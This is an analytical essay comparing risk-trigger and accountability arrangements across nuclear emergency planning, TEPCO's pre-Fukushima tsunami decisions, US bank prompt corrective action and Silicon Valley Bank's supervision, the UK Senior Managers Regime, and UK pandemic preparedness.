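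The emergency director, sometimes called the emergency coordinator, declares the emergency. At night this is normally the shift manager, who is already in or near the control room. Joint criteria from the NRC and FEMA, first issued in 1980, require a line of succession and someone in this post on shift at all times, with authority to start emergency actions immediately and alone. The director can delegate most tasks, but not the decisions to notify the authorities outside the station and to recommend protective action to them, though someone else can make the call itself. The restriction guards against the kind of indecision seen at Moura.

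Suppose a storm cuts every power line to a station at 2:00 p.m. The voltage readings for the outside supply fall to zero, the reactor shuts down automatically, and two diesel generators start and feed the emergency buses. Nobody is in danger yet. The shift manager finds the matching row in the table and asks the grid operator how long repairs will take. If outside power is still off at 2:15, the manager declares an Unusual Event, and should do so earlier if it is clear that the outage will last. Those 15 minutes include the time for assessment. The station notifies the state and county by 2:30.

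Some stations can draw power from a neighbouring reactor's outside supply. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Frequently Asked Question (EALFAQ) Report* (2006) includes wording that lets them count this as a power source only if they have a written procedure for it. If they cannot make the connection within 15 minutes, they declare an emergency.

At 2:40 one diesel generator fails. At 2:55, with one AC source left, the station reaches an Alert, and staff report to its emergency facilities. The second diesel generator fails at 3:10. At 3:25 the director, who may by now be a more senior manager, declares a Site Area Emergency, and the county can start using alert radios and automated telephone calls.

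Declaring a General Emergency, the top class, takes more judgement. If the director concludes at 4:00 that neither supply will return within the station's set number of hours, he or she declares it without waiting for those hours to pass. The notification, due by 4:15, includes a recommendation, commonly to evacuate everyone within about two miles and people downwind out to five. State and local officials decide whether to follow it. According to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, state response directors can also extend protective actions beyond the predefined planning zones.

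People trying to restore power can easily be too optimistic when they estimate when it will return. A later revision of the guidance removed one part of that calculation, how long a station can cope without AC power, from the trigger for a General Emergency, according to a list of changes on the NRC's website.

### Scoring the people who decide

The NRC scores stations on how well their staff do this. The inspection manual on the NRC's website gives the most weight to four of the 16 planning standards: classification, notification, estimating radiation doses, and protective action. A separate performance indicator covers drills, exercises and real events over the previous eight quarters:

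success rate = timely and accurate classifications, notifications and recommendations ÷ all opportunities to make them

A rate below 90% triggers extra inspection, and one below 70% triggers a stronger response. A station with 60 opportunities can fail six times and stay at 90%, but a seventh failure lowers its rate to 88% and triggers the extra inspection. The indicator is thus a trigger with a preset action, and it applies to the regulator as well as to the station.

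A good score in an exercise shows that staff can recognise an emergency listed in the table and practise the response to it. The exercise writers choose a scenario with a known right answer. They never test whether the station's sea wall is high enough, because no reading in the control room would show that.

### The 15.7-metre estimate

Fukushima Daiichi's original 1966 design allowed for water 3.1 metres above the reference sea level, a figure based on the tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear stations. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO used this method to increase the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, and also raised some pumps and made buildings watertight. The ground around the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres.

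The society's method assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima, where none was on record. In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, concluded that one of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2006 the government revised its guide to earthquake safety, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to check their existing stations against it. The check had to cover any tsunami that one could reasonably expect during a station's life, even if it was very unlikely.

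TEPCO's next steps became public mainly through criminal trial testimony between 2017 and 2019, which Okuyama (2026) sets out in detail in *TEPCO and its governance*. By about December 2007, the company's civil engineers had decided that the check should use the 2002 earthquake evaluation. In spring 2008, a TEPCO contractor calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres on the south side of the site, where the flood level was highest. The same calculation gave 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the seawater intakes, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012).

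The civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a sea wall. The estimate went up to Masao Yoshida, the head of the department, Kazuhiko Yamashita, its second most senior manager, and Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. Yamashita later told prosecutors that he had been very uncomfortable with the figure and had thought it unrealistic to build for it, but admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds. Yoshida, who would be in charge of the station during the accident, called himself "almost an amateur" in the subject.

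On 31 July 2008 Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 evaluation and keep the old design height until the results arrived. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers who had prepared the case for building defences, testified that he "lost heart". His group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". A third engineer expected the study to confirm that the station needed defences and thought the work would only be "delayed a little".

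The delay then blocked other work. In 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments, since they knew about sea walls but not about what flooding would do to a reactor. Sakai approached the manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of the station's equipment, who asked whether he could take a problem with no settled water level to busy manufacturers. Sakai had to agree, and his group couldn't settle the level because Muto had sent that question to the society. In the terms used earlier, the tsunami had assessors but no risk owner, because the people who could assess the hazard had no authority over the plant and those who could change the plant were waiting for a water level.

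The civil engineers also had little access to senior managers. Okuyama found only two occasions when they seem to have discussed the tsunami risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking, because the smoking room was a place to meet superiors. In March 2008, after Takao told other departments to expect a tsunami height of 12 to 13 metres, Sakai warned him to explain such things to the manager earlier. By contrast, an American shift manager does not have to build support before declaring an emergency when an emergency bus loses power.

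### What TEPCO had done by March 2011

TEPCO's final report on the safety check was due in June 2009. Japan's parliamentary commission on the accident found, in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), that the company had moved the due date to January 2016 on its own authority and that NISA did not properly supervise its progress. TEPCO blamed extra requirements after a 2007 earthquake and a shortage of qualified engineers, since every operator was doing the same work at once. Those reasons may well explain the delay, but they don't explain why the station had no temporary protection in the meantime.

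There had been a warning before 2008. The commission found that both TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level could cut off all electricity at the station. They learned this from a study group that assumed water one metre above the ground. TEPCO replied that the group had not considered how likely such a wave was. The commission concluded that NISA had made no rule about the danger and TEPCO had taken no protective step.

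TEPCO did a second trial calculation, based on a tsunami in the year 869, which gave a tsunami height of 7.8 to 8.9 metres at the intakes of its two Fukushima stations. The company also surveyed old sand deposits and found traces of the 869 tsunami up to about 4 metres above sea level in northern Fukushima Prefecture, but none in the south. The survey results did not fit the model used in the calculation, so TEPCO concluded that it needed further research.

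On 3 March 2011, at a meeting about a new edition of the earthquake evaluation, TEPCO asked officials to change a passage that could be read as saying earthquakes like that of 869 had happened repeatedly. A revised draft five days later added that the data were insufficient to tell whether they had. TEPCO (2011) lists a briefing to NISA on the company's tsunami studies that same month. The briefing took place on 7 March, more than two and a half years after Muto's decision and four days before the tsunami.

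The earthquake on 11 March cut the station's outside power at 2:46 p.m., and the diesel generators started, as they did in the hypothetical American case. The tsunami peaked at 3:37 p.m. and flooded the site to about 14 metres, leaving Units 1, 2 and 4 without on-site power. According to TEPCO's analysis, core damage in Unit 1 began at about 6:50 p.m. By then no system of emergency classes and time limits could have saved the reactor, but a good one could have led to an earlier evacuation.

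Japan's emergency law included notification duties, but these worked badly. The commission found that the prime minister's office was slow to declare an emergency. At 9:23 p.m., when officials ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave, only a fifth of the host town's residents knew of the accident. TEPCO's emergency manual relied on staff being able to read the reactor's instruments, which they could not do. About 150,000 people eventually left their homes.

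It was also unclear who was in charge at the station. On 12 March a senior TEPCO figure at the prime minister's office told Yoshida to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1, whose core was melting, because the government had not approved it. Yoshida quietly ignored him. Two days later the company's president, an economics graduate, overruled the engineers on whether to vent Unit 2 before injecting water. TEPCO's later reform plan gave the on-site commander ultimate responsibility for the response and required everyone else, including superiors, to support that person. The American criteria had required something close to this since 1980.

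### Was the estimate good enough to act on?

TEPCO defended itself in 2012 by saying that the 15.7-metre figure was a hypothetical calculation. Nobody had established a "wave source model", a description of how the seabed might move, for the trench off Fukushima. The company's engineers had used the model of an 1896 earthquake farther north and shifted its location south. A spokesman said in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* that the analysis assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". TEPCO also pointed out that no Japanese earthquake institute had foreseen the magnitude 9 earthquake that occurred, in which several sections of the fault broke together.

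The 15.7-metre estimate came close to the real flood height, but it assumed a different earthquake from the one that occurred, so it was a worse forecast than it looks. That doesn't show that TEPCO was right to wait. The company's own tsunami specialists thought the estimate strong enough to require defences, and the managers who disagreed had no competing analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that TEPCO and NISA could conceivably have predicted a massive tsunami if they had followed international practice. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, also found fault with the hazard analysis. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers may not have been a neutral reviewer. Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported that 22 of the 35 members of the committee behind its tsunami guidelines had strong ties to the nuclear industry, although the society defended the guidelines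 as objective.

Japanese courts mostly ruled for the executives. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence in 2019. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court finalized those of Muto and one colleague in March 2025. The third man, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024.

In a civil suit brought by shareholders, a court in 2022 ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO's losses of ¥13 trillion. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Tokyo High Court reversed this ruling on 6 June 2025, holding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami. TEPCO itself has had to compensate evacuees, but the state has not, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, as The Japan Times notes in *Evacuees from Fukushima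 nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). The Supreme Court reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the much larger tsunami that came.

These rulings decide who must pay or go to prison, so they depend heavily on what one person could have foreseen. A plan can set a lower threshold, requiring modest steps once an estimate is credible, before anyone knows whether it is right. In 2008, TEPCO instead kept the old tsunami height estimate until someone could prove a new one, and left the station unchanged in the meantime.

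A trigger for evidence might have required the head of the civil engineering group to tell NISA within 30 days if a calculation based on an official earthquake evaluation put water above the 10-metre ground level. Within a year, the station would have had to fit watertight doors to its electrical rooms and keep charged batteries, a generator and pumps on high ground. If the scientific review was still unfinished after two years, the higher figure would have become the design height. These periods are illustrative, but if they had started on 31 July 2008, the doors and spare equipment would have been in place 19 months before the tsunami. A sea wall might not have been ready in time, and by the Supreme Court's reasoning it might have failed anyway, which is a reason to prefer measures that still help when water gets in. A trigger like this would also lead some stations to spend money preparing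 for floods that never came.

In February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered the licence holders of all 104 US power reactors to take interim protective measures, although there was no agreed probability of another attack. Japan's parliamentary commission concluded that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the measures in section B.5.b of that order on to TEPCO and TEPCO had adopted them.

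## Banks: capital triggers, unresolved findings and named senior managers

Since 1991, US banking law has required regulators to take specified steps by specified deadlines as a bank's capital falls. TEPCO had no rule of this kind. British law since 2016 has concentrated on naming the senior managers responsible. Silicon Valley Bank is a hard test of the American approach because it failed in March 2023 before its capital had fallen far enough to trigger the required steps.

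### How prompt corrective action works

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold everything at the value in its accounts and repaid everyone it owed. Losses reduce capital first. Once capital is gone, they fall on depositors and on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the government body that insures deposits up to at least $250,000. Owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose, so they may gamble on a recovery, and a regulator may be tempted to wait for one. Prompt corrective action limits how long the owners can gamble and the regulator can wait. Its purpose, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund.

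Regulators measure capital in several ways. A risk-based ratio divides it by the bank's assets after weighting them for risk, so that an ordinary business loan counts in full and a US Treasury bond counts as zero. A leverage ratio uses total assets without weights. The strictest definition of capital, common equity tier 1 (CET1), is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. Tier 1 and total capital add other instruments that can absorb losses. eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions* gives these levels, as of June 2026, for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises:

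| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | CET1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
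| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

A bank must pass every test to stay in the top two categories. The largest banks face an additional leverage test.

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any parent company must guarantee the plan up to a limit. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not increase its total assets from one quarter to the next, and it generally needs approval to open branches, buy companies or enter new lines of business. A bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan in time is treated as if it were significantly undercapitalised.

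Suppose a bank has $1,000 million in assets, or $700 million after risk-weighting, and $80 million in capital, all common equity. It then loses money on business loans. Each loss reduces its capital, total assets and risk-weighted assets by the same amount.

| Date | Losses so far | Capital left | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $0 | $80m | 11.4% | 8.0% | Well capitalised |
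| 31 March | $15m | $65m | 9.5% | 6.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 30 June | $30m | $50m | 7.5% | 5.2% | Undercapitalised |
| 30 September | $45m | $35m | 5.3% | 3.7% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 31 December | $65m | $15m | 2.4% | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised |

In June the leverage ratio is still high enough for the top category, but the total capital ratio has fallen below 8%. The bank's plan is due by 14 August. If the bank submits it that day, the regulator generally has 60 days, until 13 October, to decide on it. By then the bank has fallen another category, and the regulator must take at least one stronger step. The law presumes that the regulator will make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, and cap the interest it pays on deposits. The bank also cannot give senior executives a bonus or pay rise without the regulator's written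 approval.

After 31 December the regulator has 90 days, until 31 March, to put the bank into receivership or, with the FDIC's agreement, conservatorship. It can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that action is better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must put it into receivership. The remaining exception requires, among other things, that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify that the bank is viable.

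Closure is therefore the default, and delaying it takes work. The imaginary bank also closes while its accounts still show $15 million in capital, which leaves some capital to absorb losses if its assets turn out to be worth less than recorded.

### Silicon Valley Bank stayed above the thresholds

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited the money they had raised, and it invested much of this money in long-term government-backed bonds. Uninsured deposits made up over 94% of the total at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Customers with uninsured deposits have a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

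During 2022 interest rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5%. Older bonds paying low rates lost value, but under accounting rules a bank does not have to deduct such losses from its capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. SVB had classified most of its bonds this way. Risk weights did not account for the fall in value either, because they mainly reflect the chance that a borrower will default, which was tiny for these bonds.

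At the end of 2022 the bank reported $15.5 billion in equity, about 7.4% of its $209 billion in assets. Its parent company's CET1 ratio was 12%, above the average for similar-sized banks, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Supervisors rated capital satisfactory.

The bonds SVB intended to hold to maturity had meanwhile lost $15.2 billion in value. Subtracting that from the reported equity leaves $0.3 billion, less than 0.2% of assets. If the bank had recovered a quarter of the loss through lower taxes, equity would have been about 2% of assets, roughly the level at which the law calls for closure. This calculation is harsh on a bank whose depositors stay, as SVB's managers assumed theirs would, because such a bank will eventually get its money back in full.

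On 8 March 2023 the parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and by the morning of 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion. A 90-day deadline was too long for a two-day run, so the capital trigger would have had to work months earlier, but it counted losses only after the bank had recognised them. AI developers also have to choose a measure when they decide which test result should require stronger safeguards.

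The 1991 law does let regulators consider more than capital. After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Federal Reserve may reclassify a well-capitalised bank as "adequately capitalised" if the bank has not corrected a less-than-satisfactory rating in an area such as management. SVB received such a rating in August 2022. But the Federal Reserve does not have to use this power, and using it would have moved SVB down only one category, still above the level where the mandatory growth limits and capital plan begin.

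### Thirty-one open findings

SVB's supervisors had 31 findings open against the bank on the day it failed, about three times as many as at comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own 2023 review. A finding is either a "matter requiring attention" or, if more serious, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The review lists the findings' opening dates, which show how long the bank had left them unresolved.

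| Year opened | Still open on 10 March 2023 | Of these, "immediate" | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | Oversight of technology risk |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 | Fixing computer vulnerabilities |
| 2021 | 12 | 4 | Liquidity stress tests; emergency funding plan |
| 2022 | 15 | 6 | Board effectiveness; interest-rate modelling |
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | Management of outside suppliers |

Fifteen of the findings were more than a year old, and seven of those were more than two. The oldest dated from June 2019. The finding on computer vulnerabilities required "immediate" attention and had been open for two years and nine months. Age alone doesn't prove neglect, because some problems take years to fix, especially in computer systems. But a director of the bank told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, and the Federal Reserve found that the board often treated findings as a compliance exercise.

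Only seven of the 31 findings dealt directly with liquidity or interest-rate risk, the two hazards that brought the bank down. Six dated from November 2021. The seventh, on interest-rate modelling, came in November 2022, less than four months before the failure. Examiners had noted weaknesses in this area in 2020 and 2021, but had passed them on as advisories or spoken remarks, which do not count as findings. SVB had been breaching its own long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017.

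Managers also changed how the bank measured its risks instead of reducing them. In April 2022, after the bank breached an interest-rate limit, they altered their assumptions about how long deposits would stay. From July the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and managers switched to less conservative assumptions. Cliff had described mines that similarly raised the evacuation level as gas readings approached it.

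### Why supervisors did not escalate

When the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco formed a new team to supervise SVB in 2021, the team inherited good ratings for the bank, including the top score for liquidity. In November 2021 the team issued six findings on liquidity. It also considered rating governance deficient, but it and other Federal Reserve staff decided they lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. Staff at the Board of Governors, which oversees the regional reserve banks, then allowed a six-month delay in issuing the next ratings.

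Supervisors downgraded the bank on 17 August 2022. Under the Federal Reserve's rating system, a deficient rating creates a presumption that supervisors will take at least informal enforcement action. The supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, in which a bank agrees to make specified corrections. Several groups, including lawyers and the state regulator, had to review it, and some wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. The memorandum was still a draft after more than seven months of work, when the bank failed.

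The rating system therefore had a trigger that did not depend on capital, and SVB met it almost seven months before the run. But the preset action had no deadline, so the staff drafting the memorandum could keep consulting one another indefinitely. Prompt corrective action, by contrast, gives a regulator 60 days to judge a capital plan and 90 to close a bank.

Authority was also unclear. The San Francisco staff could formally change ratings, but in practice they sought agreement from the Board's staff, who also assessed their performance. Enforcement against a bank of SVB's size required the Board staff's approval. Interviewees described pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers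 would not support it.

Supervisory resources were also a factor. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. But hours increased sharply in 2022, and the new team warned its superiors. On 1 December 2022 it reported that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. In mid-February 2023 a briefing to the Board named SVB's parent as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks", but neither the report nor the briefing triggered a deadline for action.

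It is unclear whether faster escalation would have saved SVB, and the review draws only cautious conclusions about causes from a single failure. A memorandum signed in autumn 2022 could not have reversed the fall in bond prices, but it might have made the bank raise capital earlier and prepare to borrow from the Federal Reserve. SVB had not tested its capacity to do so in 2022. The review concluded that better access to emergency funding would probably not have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly.

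### Triggers that do not depend on capital

GAO recommended that Congress consider requiring triggers based on signs of trouble other than low capital, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. It had argued since the 1990s that capital falls too late to give good warning. Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after SVB, also had strong capital ratios. In 2018 the FDIC had raised concerns about Signature's liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan, and these remained open until 2023. The FDIC took enforcement action one day before the bank failed. The two failures were then estimated to cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion.

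GAO also wanted the Federal Reserve to state more precisely when examiners should escalate a finding. The existing guidance listed ten factors, including the number of open findings, but set no threshold for that number. The tenth factor was any other circumstance that warranted action. Examiners can justify almost any decision under guidance like this, including waiting.

There is some evidence that a different measure would have worked at SVB. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB's parent would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. Its assets of about $212 billion were below the rule's $250 billion threshold, but the rule also covered firms with at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB's parent would have been about 9% short of the requirement in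 December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The rule might have led the firm to hold more easily sold assets, but according to the review, the firm might instead have limited its foreign exposure to stay outside the rule.

Federal Reserve officials objected that specific criteria would limit examiners' discretion to judge new risks. This objection applies to criteria that replace judgement. A report from the Bank for International Settlements, which GAO cites, proposes rules as a minimum, with examiners free to act earlier. FDIC officials thought that new triggers would cost little to implement but might be too closely based on the last crisis to detect the next one. They also worried that the public might see some triggers as restrictions on lending.

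The worry about preparing only for the last crisis applies strongly to a trigger based on bond losses. It applies much less to a trigger based on how long a bank has left a finding open, because that trigger works for any type of hazard. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement if a matter requiring the board's attention was repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. GAO thought this policy, had it been in place, could have prompted a discussion about Signature as early as 2019, but not necessarily action, since examiners only had to consider enforcement.

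A stricter version might, for example, send every "immediate" finding to enforcement after 12 months unless a named senior supervisor signed a reason for waiting. At SVB, this rule would have applied to the computer vulnerabilities in June 2021 and to two liquidity findings in November 2022, only four months before the run. It would also give examiners a reason to avoid writing findings, and it would not have covered SVB's interest-rate problem while examiners raised it only in advisories and conversation.

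Existing laws already let regulators act on problems other than low capital. Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act sets standards for matters such as management and interest-rate risk, but amendments in 1994 gave regulators wide freedom over when to enforce them. The FDIC told GAO that it had used the section to escalate concerns three times since January 2018, and the Federal Reserve had not used it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to write an early-intervention rule for large bank holding companies using measures besides capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a version in 2012, but GAO's second *Bank Supervision* report found in November 2024 that the rule was still unfinished.

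### What US supervisors changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since moved towards fewer findings, with more emphasis on financial harm. On 27 August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a final rule, first proposed in October 2025. It takes effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for enforcement, as imprudent conduct that has materially harmed a bank's finances or, if continued, is likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

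The test for a matter requiring attention is somewhat lower. Examiners may issue one if imprudent conduct could reasonably be expected to cause such harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law. They can still comment on weak policies and paperwork, but may not treat those comments like formal findings. The OCC and FDIC declined in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) to set a percentage for "likely", a dollar figure for "material" or a time frame for the expected harm.

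Supporters of the new standard argued that examiners had given banks too many findings that had little to do with financial risk, and SVB's list of findings partly supports this complaint. Critics replied that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent, and that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies said the second point did not match their experience. They believe that examiners could have caught the risks at SVB under the new standard, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable in 2022.

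That may be true of the interest-rate risk. But SVB's supervisors had already issued dozens of findings. They were slow because they kept looking for more proof, and a rule that sets a higher bar for findings could encourage the same habit. The rule also states that failing to fix a finding is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, which weakens the case for escalating a finding because of its age.

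The rule would not have covered SVB, whose federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports that the OCC also revised its enforcement manual and published its manual on supervisory findings for the first time, so banks can now read the procedures examiners follow.

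GAO's main proposals have made little progress. Its online record of the recommendations shows that Congress had not acted on the new triggers by February 2026. In August 2026, three years and five months after SVB failed, Federal Reserve staff said they were still evaluating their escalation procedures. In one practical improvement, the FDIC had introduced systems by August 2025 to track its less serious recommendations, which it previously had no central record of.

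### Naming the person: the UK Senior Managers Regime

None of these American rules specifies which banker is responsible for a particular hazard. Britain tried to assign that responsibility after the 2008 financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both Houses, concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. By then, the regulator had fined one executive at HBOS, a large bank rescued in 2008.

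The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 for banks and the largest investment firms, and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these statements fit together. Regulators also list responsibilities that a bank must assign to someone, including managing its capital, funding and liquidity. If SVB had been a British bank, a named executive would have been answerable for its failed stress tests.

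If a bank breaks a rule, a regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but reversed this in 2016 before any regulator had used the original rule. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct, says it judges managers by what they could have known at the time.

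The "reasonable steps" standard is flexible enough to cover hazards that nobody listed in advance, but it leaves the manager to decide when a worsening figure calls for action. A trigger is meant to replace that daily judgement. A bank can add its own triggers by attaching limits and deadlines to each responsibility, and a manager who followed them would have good evidence of having acted reasonably.

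Regulators have penalised few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A 2023 case was a closer test of responsibility for a known hazard. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the move. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines. The PRA could bring the case against Abarca because he was the named person responsible, but it fined him five years after the failure.

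The small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators still struggle to prove fault. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, most of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their regulator and the evaluation had no comparison group outside the regime. It is stronger evidence that banks now know who is responsible for what, since they have to document it. Personal liability could also make managers less willing to report bad news.

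In July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden. The Treasury consulted on reducing the number of roles that need advance approval and on removing from statute the separate system for firms to certify less senior staff. The FCA and PRA proposed smaller changes that needed no new law, with final rules planned for 2026. Firms could already let someone cover an unexpected absence from a senior post for 12 weeks without approval. Under one proposal, that person could stay on while the regulator considered an application made within the 12 weeks. This would make it easier to avoid a vacancy, but an unapproved deputy could be in charge for longer. Another proposal would give firms more time to send regulators updated statements of responsibilities. That would save paperwork, but a regulator trying to find out who is in charge might be using an outdated document.

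## Pandemic planning in the United Kingdom

An influenza pandemic headed the British government's published list of national risks for years before Covid-19. The government had a department in charge of this risk, a national strategy for it and a programme of exercises. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the UK was nonetheless ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone Covid-19. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had thought the country among the best prepared in the world.

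### Why the plans centred on influenza

The National Security Risk Assessment is a classified review of the most serious risks to the country over the next two to five years. Government departments and local emergency partnerships, called local resilience forums, use it for planning. The government publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Officials rate each risk for likelihood and impact, and they judge the impact from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event.

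The scenario matters more than the score because it tells planners how much to prepare for. In the 2017 register's scenario for pandemic influenza, half the population could fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people could die. Its scenario for emerging infectious diseases, which included new coronaviruses, was several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Anyone planning from these entries would prepare for mass illness only from influenza. By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, more than 2,000 times the register's upper figure for emerging diseases.

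The low figure had some history behind it, as these approximate numbers from Hallett show.

| Outbreak | Virus | UK deaths | Widespread infection without symptoms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish flu, 1918–20 | Influenza | 228,000 | Yes |
| Asian flu, 1957–59 | Influenza | 5,000 | Yes |
| Hong Kong flu, 1968–70 | Influenza | 37,500 | Yes |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Coronavirus | 0 | No |
| Swine flu, 2009–10 | Influenza | 457 | Yes |
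| MERS, from 2012 | Coronavirus | 3 | Not at first, but more reports over time |
| Covid-19, from 2019 | Coronavirus | 225,668 | Yes |

Two outbreaks are a very small sample for predicting how the next coronavirus will behave. SARS was easier to contain because people rarely carried it without symptoms, but a related virus would not necessarily share that trait. Hallett accepted that influenza was the biggest predictable threat and that giving it priority was reasonable, but not to the point of effectively excluding everything else.

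The national strategy, from 2011, dealt only with influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it gave officials little reason to build a large system for testing, contact tracing and isolation. The government virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

### One lead department and a crowd of committees

Under the lead government department model, each national risk belongs to the department that handles the subject day to day. That department identifies the risk and makes sure that planning, response and recovery arrangements exist. The Department of Health and Social Care was the lead department for pandemics. The model gives every risk an owner with relevant expertise, but that owner is an institution with thousands of staff. A pandemic also quickly affects schools, borders, employers and prisons, over which a health department has no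 authority.

Hallett recommended abolishing the model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect all of society. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the government, would be responsible for them instead.

Many other bodies shared the work, and the inquiry's charts of them became known as "spaghetti diagrams". Hallett found that committees and sub-committees overlapped, that the division of responsibilities was unclear, and that the work had moved too far from ministers and senior officials for them to oversee it. No witness gave a substantive reason for the complexity, and several said only that the people inside the system understood it.

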